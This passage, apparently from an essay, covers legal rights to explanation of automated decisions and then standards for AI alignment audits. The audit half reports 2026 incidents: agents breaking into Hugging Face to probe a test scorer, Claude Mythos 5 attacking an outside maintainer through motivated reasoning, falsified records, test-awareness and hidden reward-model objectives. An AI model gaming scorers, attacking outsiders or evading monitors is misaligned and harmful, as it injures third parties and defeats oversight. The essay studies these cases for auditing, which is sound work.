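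This person must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output, but the tenant has no equivalent right. The landlord also doesn't have to correct "opinions, predictions, scores". Ben could therefore make the landlord record that he can't manage stairs, but he might not be able to make it correct the 9 that a clerk typed instead of his 4. The state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on what the notices must contain, and those rules could require more.

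The law doesn't cover calculators, or spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. It may not apply to a clerk who reads six totals off a spreadsheet and picks the largest, but it does apply to a program that does the same. This distinction is strange, because Ana's result and the reasons for it would be identical.

California's privacy agency adopted its rules in 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions. Businesses must tell people about the technology beforehand and let them opt out, though in many cases they can offer an appeal to a person instead. On request, they must explain the logic well enough for someone to understand how the technology processed her information to produce its output.

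Opting out is awkward when one search decides for everybody. If Ana opts out, a person has to choose her flat, and the program can then assign only the other two. That would change the search for Ben and Cleo, who didn't opt out.

### What Ana would learn under each law

Each of these laws applies only if the outcome is serious enough, and Ana's may not be, because she did get a flat. If we assume that she qualifies, and treat her flats as loans for the credit rules, she would get the following.

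| Law | What the office would have to tell her | Closest view of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | How the program used her scores, and possibly what different scores would have done | What made the difference |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The program's role and the decision's "main elements" | The answer to the question asked |
| US credit law | The principal reasons in her own file, of which there are none | What made the difference |
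| Colorado | The program's role and the kinds of data it used, with a review by a person | A checked result |
| California | How the program turned her information into a result | The search as the explanation |

None of the laws requires a single reason that covers all the losing assignments. That is sensible, because such a reason may not exist, and requiring one would encourage offices to invent it.

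All of the laws are hard to apply to Ana because they direct the office to her data and her file, while the reason she missed flat 1 is how much Ben would lose by leaving it. Article 86 is the most adaptable, since "main elements of the decision" could include a comparison with the other applicants. But on a loose reading of those words, an office could comply by telling her that it considered her suitability scores.

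### The risk of an empty formality

BEUC worries that, without clear guidelines, the right in Article 86 will become "a purely formal obligation". It wants explanations to cover the system's purpose, the specific data and how they led to the outcome. It also wants companies to provide explanations without being asked, and to give reasons if they refuse a request. *The Right to Explanation*, a critique of Article 86, adds that automated systems are opaque and work from correlations, so there may be little in them for people to understand.

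In a 2017 criticism of the GDPR, the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use individual rights to information, and that a right to explanation may therefore create an illusion of control.

The complaint about correlations is convincing for a neural network, because feature attribution has limits and a short account of a refusal may misdescribe the network. It is much less convincing for a search, because people wrote the objective and the list of options, and an office that explains these accurately isn't inventing a reason.

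When a decision comes from a search, a false explanation is more likely to come from the form of the letter. Suppose a law requires the office to base its explanation on Ana's own data. An officer trying to comply might write "Flat 2 was the best match for your needs", which is false because flat 1 suits her better. A law that requires an explanation based only on the person's own data can therefore lead an honest office to give a false explanation, even though a true one would fit in one sentence.

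Edwards and Veale's criticism applies to any standard that relies on individuals to complain. It is a good reason to have somebody check allocations routinely, but it doesn't justify leaving Ana without an answer if she asks.

### A standard for decisions reached by search

A person whose result comes from a search should be able to get five things from whoever made the decision:

1. They should tell her the objective, the rule for breaking ties and who chose them.
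2. They should tell her which options the program compared, and whether it proved that its choice was the best or stopped when it had found a good one.
3. They should show her the data about her that the program used, exactly as it used them, and tell her where each item came from.
4. They should answer her own foil, by working out what the best available result would have been if she had got what she asked about.
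5. They should give her a way to have the search checked, and keep a log of the run so that the check covers what the program actually did.

For Ana, all of this fits into a short letter:

> The council's housing committee decided in January to allocate flats in the way that gives the highest total suitability score. A program compared all six ways of giving the three flats to the three applicants. If there is a tie, it chooses at random. Based on your application form, your scores were 9 for flat 1, 8 for flat 2 and 5 for flat 3. You did not get flat 1 because, although it would have suited you 1 point better than flat 2, the other applicants would have lost 4 points between them, however we housed them. The city auditor holds all the scores and can check this for you. You can write to us if one of your scores is wrong, or to the committee if you think it should not decide by the total.

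The letter answers the process and optimality questions. It can't settle the justification question, but it identifies the choice she would have to challenge and who made it. It doesn't explain why all five other assignments were not chosen, since she didn't ask about most of them. Vredenburgh's argument about representing one's own interests most strongly supports the first and third items.

The fourth item is a comparison under the actual scores, not the change in scores that would have produced a different result. The CJEU's suggestion about varying the data is closer to the latter. The comparison is better for decisions like Ana's because it has one correct answer, so the office can't pick the version that suits it. The office also doesn't have to search for the smallest change in the data that would alter the result, which can be harder than making the original decision.

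### Trying the standard on other cases

In the version where a clerk typed 9 instead of 4 as Ben's score for flat 2, the third item would reveal the error because Ben's letter would include the 9. Under Colorado's law, the notice might state only that the office had used suitability scores from its own records.

If the office had left an empty fourth flat off the list, anybody who knew about the flat could spot the omission from the second item. None of the five laws clearly requires this information, though the choice of options can matter as much as the scores.

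If an officer had picked 2-1-3 as a favour to Ben, a recount wouldn't reveal it. The check therefore has to include the log, which would show that the program never ran or ran only after the officer had decided.

The kidney exchange with three patients, any two of whom could swap, is a harder test. The patient left out asks why the hospital chose the others. The best result that includes her is also one swap, so the objective gives no reason to leave her out. The hospital can only tell her that there was a tie and how the tie was broken. That answer is uncomfortable but true, and it is why the first item includes the tie-breaking rule. If the program kept the first solution it found, her place in a list decided whether she got a kidney. She should be able to learn that and object to it.

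The standard covers less of a decision if a trained model produced the scores. The office could show Ana that the program used a 9 for flat 1, and compare the assignments correctly, without being able to explain the 9. It should then also give her the facts about her that went into the model and the results of tests of the model's accuracy. She could correct a false fact, but she would have to rely on the tests for the rest. When a network computes a loan refusal in one pass, there are no rival assignments to compare, so the fourth item is of little use, and the CJEU's suggestion about changed data is more useful.

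### Objections to the standard

The main cost of these explanations is usually staff time. An office could limit it by including the first three items and the auditor's address in every letter, and working out comparisons only for people who ask. Problems like the housing office's take little computing. With twenty applicants and twenty flats, each applicant could ask about nineteen other flats, which makes 380 further problems, and a modern program can solve each in well under a second. In harder problems, such as a large kidney exchange, a single answer may take as long as the original run.

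Companies may object that the objective or the data are trade secrets. Colorado's law lets a company withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the consumer that it is withholding something. The EU's arrangement is better because an authority or a court sees the information and decides whether to disclose it. That arrangement would suit the detailed weights in a scoring formula, which a competitor could copy. But the person affected should be told the objective, since otherwise she can't tell what she is contesting. A public office has no competitors and very little reason to keep its objective secret.

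The objection about gaming is more serious. Once Ana knows the office maximises the total, she can work out that lowering her scores for flats 2 and 3 might get her flat 1. If those scores come from a preference form she fills in herself, she can learn from an honest letter how to mislead the office.

Secrecy is a poor defence, because people who have an adviser or a friend in the office will learn the rule anyway, and only the others will go on answering honestly. The office could instead base the scores on facts it can verify, such as the distance to an applicant's work. Where it must rely on applicants' reports, it could use a procedure in which lying never helps, such as letting applicants take turns choosing a flat in random order. But this would lower the average total. If the scores reflect what each applicant would choose, the six possible orders give totals of 17, 17, 20, 18, 17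 and 15, an average of about 17.3, compared with the 20 that the search guarantees. The committee that chooses the objective should decide whether openness justifies losing nearly three points.

The most difficult objection is the privacy of the other applicants, because any real answer to Ana's question contains information about them. Telling her that Ben and Cleo would lose 4 points between them reveals something about both. Telling her only that they would lose more than she would gain would hardly improve on "every alternative scored lower", because she could have inferred nearly as much from the objective and the result.

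A combined figure usually reveals little about any one person. If Ana asks about both of the other flats, she gets two figures, too few to determine Ben's and Cleo's six scores. With twenty applicants, she would get nineteen figures for the others' 380 scores. To prevent her from learning more, the office should accept only foils about her own flat and refuse to tell her, for example, how much Ben would lose by swapping with Cleo.

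The protection disappears when there is only one other applicant. If Ana and Ben were competing for flats 1 and 2 alone, Ana would learn from the same sentence that flat 2 suits Ben exactly 4 points less well than flat 1. If she knows that flat 2 has stairs, she might guess that he has a disability he has told nobody about. The office should instead send the figures to the data protection authority, as the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling provides for, and the authority should confirm to Ana that the comparison is correct. Not getting the full reason would be a real loss to her, but a smaller one than the disclosure would be to Ben.

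## What audits of AI behaviour should require

Ana's letter has to explain one allocation. An auditor deciding whether the office may keep using its program must also know what the program will do for people who haven't applied yet. That is easy here because the program is instructed to keep the assignment with the highest total, so the auditor can work out the result for any table of scores in advance.

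An *alignment audit* investigates whether an AI system pursues the aims its developers intended, and why it acted as it did. The system is often an *agent*, a language model that carries out a long task by running programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Nobody wrote an objective into the finished model, so the auditor has to infer from its past behaviour what it will do in new situations. The explanation "It took the action that scored highest" can mean three different things.

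### Three kinds of search behind an action

An explanation of a decision may refer to training. Developers have a model attempt many tasks, score the attempts and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. An agent may then cheat on a test because cheating scored well in training, without comparing any options at the time.

It may instead mean that the agent searched while it worked, by trying many actions and continuing with whatever got results.

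Or the software around the model may have had it attempt the same task several times and used a scorer to pick which attempt to keep. This is closest to Ana's case, since it has a list of options and a rule for choosing among them. Choosing this way can also change behaviour a great deal. Suppose a model cheats in 1 per cent of its attempts and the scorer always prefers a cheating attempt. If the software keeps the best of 100, the chance of keeping a cheating one is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent.

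| Kind of search | What "it scored highest" means | Record that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Similar behaviour earned high scores before | The training tasks, scoring rules and scores, with saved copies of the model from different stages |
| Trial and error | The action worked better than others the agent tried | A full log of actions and results, stored where the agent can't change it |
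| Choice among attempts | The attempt beat the others on the list | Every attempt, including the rejected ones, with its score and the scorer itself |

The training record is the hardest evidence to use. It can show that cheating earned high scores, but to show that those scores caused the cheating, developers would have to retrain a copy of the model without them and see whether it still cheats.

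### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

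METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scorer worked. Each agent had to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw, and the test's creators estimate that this was impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the targets. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. Within hours they had worked out the answers, but they believed the scorer would also read the records of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face.

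OpenAI was not using any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. An auditor who knew only the real scoring rule would have predicted that they would do this and stop. The attack makes sense only given what the agents wrongly believed about the rule, and it makes little sense as an attempt to steal the answers.

METR's evidence for this account included about 1,300 transcripts, which contained the agents' reasoning. To check how complete this set was, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board.

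There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5 per cent of the attackers ran on. METR found that these analyst agents often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and it can't rule out that the analysts lied. At least 96 transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified, although the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests.

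A more basic weakness is that METR could not rerun the model that did most of the attacking, because OpenAI had withdrawn it after the incident. METR's explanation implies that agents who knew how the scoring really worked would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, but nobody could test that on this model.

METR's account describes trial and error by the agents. It doesn't explain how training had made them willing to behave this way, because that was outside the agreed scope. The Decoder reports that METR's questions for a full investigation include whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

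### Replaying an attack with the facts changed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst of them, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test.

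Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, which suggests an innocent explanation: it attacked because it thought that no real person was involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run:

1. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the code, and had the agent's software summarise the work so far, as it routinely does in long tasks.
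2. They edited the summary in up to 16 places to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program made up the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

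After about four edits, on average, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every observed run. With a further section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An honest mistake about the maintainer can't explain the attack, because correcting the mistake didn't prevent it. Giving the model the facts about the maintainer changed its answers to questions but not its actions, whereas a direct prohibition stopped most of the attacks. Reading the original transcript more closely could not have shown this.

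Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in *motivated reasoning*, reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to continue with the task. They list 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had merely been careless, some should have favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

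This explanation can be tested further by making the maintainer's approval useless for the task. The bad arguments should then become rarer, because the model would gain nothing by denying that the maintainer was real.

The explanation also affects how much auditors can learn from a model's written reasoning. METR treated the agents' reasoning as evidence of their motives, but Mythos 5's reasoning made a harmful action look acceptable. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found after a separate incident that its monitoring would probably have missed the behaviour for this reason.

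They tentatively trace the problem to training that favours finishing tasks, but call their evidence indirect because they lack the information Anthropic has about how it trained the model. The two organisations shared their findings, let a few researchers on each side read the unredacted transcripts, and published separate reports. Anthropic's report examines the main transcript in depth and then the other eight.

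In replays covering seven models, all but Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

### The same restraint for different reasons

To find out whether the behaviour was limited to one incident, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. The table shows how often each model attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning for stopping before that stage.

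| Model | Attempted the final stage | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
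| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores. But the main reason for not attacking in GPT-5.5's reasoning was that the attack would probably fail. If that reasoning is a fair guide to its behaviour, GPT-5.5 might attack where success looked more likely.

A model may also hold back because it recognises a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether those models behave better or are better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

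Anthropic's audit of the later Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this figure doesn't show in which direction the choices changed, or by how much. Replaying each scenario with and without the signs that revealed the test could help here too.

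### Looking for an objective that somebody has hidden

These methods are hard to evaluate because nobody knows the true explanation to compare their results with. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by giving a model an objective themselves. They trained a version of Claude to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model had learned that reward models supposedly score recipes higher when they contain chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model.

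"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" describes four teams that looked for a hidden objective in a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Four teams are too few to show which kind of access mattered most, but the result suggests that questioning a model may not be enough for an audit.

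The model also exploited flaws that it had read about but that training had never rewarded it for exploiting. A list of the behaviour that had scored well would not have included these cases, but an auditor who had identified the objective could have predicted them.

### Whether an output arose for the normal reason

Auditors may be unable to state an objective briefly, or at all. In 2022 ARC proposed a test that doesn't require a person to understand the explanation for what a network does, though ARC's larger plan still depends on finding such explanations. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information it holds internally.) The model may predict the same picture of a diamond either because the diamond will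 still be there or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras.

One could explain the prediction by saying that training rewarded the model for matching reality. ARC calls this the *teleological* explanation. But once the weights are fixed, they determine the output however they came about, so there should also be a *mechanistic* explanation that refers only to the weights and the inputs. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* uses the mechanistic kind:

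1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is.
2. Have a program find an explanation of how the model's computation produces that prediction in those cases. It may be far too long for anyone to read.
3. When the model predicts a safe diamond in a new case, test whether the same explanation accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, raise an alarm.

The collected cases may include some undetected tampering, so ARC adds a margin for error. Suppose the program finds three unlabelled mechanisms that make the diamond appear safe: nobody tries to steal it (95 per cent of cases), guards stop a thief (4.5 per cent), or somebody tampers with the cameras (0.5 per cent). The auditor doesn't know which mechanisms are bad, but is confident that bad ones account for at most 1 per cent of cases. Any set that covers at least 99 per cent of cases could therefore be the complete set of good ones.

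The first two mechanisms together cover 99.5 per cent of cases, so tampering may not be one of the good mechanisms, and a new case of tampering triggers the alarm. Every set of mechanisms that covers at least 99 per cent includes the guards, so a new case in which guards stop a thief passes.

The test can also reject good behaviour. If guards had stopped a thief in only 0.4 per cent of cases, and nobody had tried to steal the diamond in 99.1 per cent, the absence of thieves would be a sufficient explanation on its own. The test would then flag a successful defence just as it flags tampering. ARC regards this as a serious problem when people want an AI to do new things. It considers adding a second sensor as one remedy, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Both sensors respond to the diamond's presence, whether nobody came or guards stopped a thief, but a tamperer has to fake each reading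 separately.

Auditors can't simply apply ARC's test to a large model, because ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation when it wrote about the test. The test is still a good standard to aim for, because it addresses what an auditor most needs to know. For a model such as GPT-5.5, that is whether its restraint in a new scenario arises in the same way as its restraint in cases where people have confirmed that it was respecting the limits of its task.

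An auditor can run a rough version of the test by replaying the decision, without access to the system's inner workings. Suppose someone has secretly altered the housing program so that it always gives Ben flat 1. For the real scores, it still returns 2-1-3 with a total of 20, and a recount finds nothing wrong. The auditor then changes Ben's score for flat 2 from 4 to 8. The honest program would return 1-2-3, which now totals 21, but the altered program still returns 2-1-3. Its original output was right only because the best allocation happened to give Ben flat 1.

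### Five requirements for an audit

An audit that claims to explain why an AI system acted as it did should provide the following:

1. *The objective.* The auditor should state what the system was trying to achieve, what the scoring really rewarded and what the system believed it rewarded.
2. *The options.* The auditor should list the actions or attempts that the system considered, including those it rejected, and estimate how much the record leaves out.
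3. *The selection rule.* The auditor should say whether the action came from training, trial and error or a choice among attempts, and produce the record for each kind of search claimed.
4. *Replays.* The auditor should rerun the case several times with the facts that the explanation cites changed, and again with other facts changed, including signs of a test.
5. *Predictions.* The auditor should write down what the explanation implies for new cases before running them, and somebody else should choose the cases.

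METR's investigation covered the objective and the options well but could not run replays with the main model. Järviniemi and colleagues did replays well and tried many new cases, but they had only indirect evidence about training. Only the developer can supply what each team lacked, so the standard has to bind developers too. OpenAI had good reason to withdraw a model that had attacked another company, but a developer in that position should keep a secured copy for auditors to run in isolation.

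The second requirement also applies to the auditor's own search, because a report that nothing else went wrong is only as reliable as the search behind it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and reported three. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is much better evidence, but it still depends on the filter's accuracy and on Claude's judgement of its own family of models.

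Replays can begin before anything goes wrong. In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues varied four models' motivation, activity and autonomy, and whether they faced replacement, and confirmed no cases of sabotage (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test by AISI in which Astra attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models had.

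Meeting all five requirements would be expensive. METR's six days of work used about $400,000 worth of computing and covered only part of the list. It would be reasonable to require all five for serious incidents and for powerful models before release, and only the logs for everything else.

### Whether "it scored highest" predicts anything

A sceptic may object that the explanation "it scored highest" predicts nothing, because it fits whatever an agent does, whether the agent attacks or refuses.

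In the Hugging Face incident, some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to help the others. This seems to refute the idea that each agent maximized its own score. But some of them believed they had already ruined their own chances, so perhaps they had nothing to lose. One could explain any remaining cases by saying that the agents also valued one another's scores. Either explanation might be true, but anyone who is free to choose the objective after seeing the action can always find one that fits.

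The first three requirements remove that freedom by making the auditor state the objective, the options and the rule separately from the action. For the housing program, they yield definite predictions, and a single table on which the program missed the highest total would refute the explanation. The same is true when a scorer picks one of several attempts, because anyone with the attempts and the scorer can work out which one it will keep.

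Explaining an agent's behaviour as trial and error gives weaker predictions, but they can still be proved wrong. An agent that attacks Hugging Face only to learn about the scorer should stop pursuing the attack once it no longer helps with that. METR describes one important coordinating agent that seemed to stop after others found no connection between Hugging Face and the test's targets. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

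The objection largely succeeds against explanations from training. Suppose the office had chosen its program by testing candidates on past rounds, and two had perfect scores, one that maximises the total and one that follows the staff's rule of thumb. "It scored highest" is true of both, yet they would give different results if neither Ana nor Cleo could use flat 3. An auditor can't tell from past scores which program the office has. Auditors should therefore treat an explanation from training as a hypothesis until it has correctly predicted new cases.

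The predictions also have to be more accurate than an uninformed guess. Somebody who always predicted that Mythos 5 would attempt the final stage of an attack would have been right in 60 per cent of the simulated runs.

Rare behaviour is harder to test. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack. At a rate of one in 10,000, 30,000 agents would produce about three dangerous runs. Developers therefore need to keep logging and checking what their agents do after the audit.
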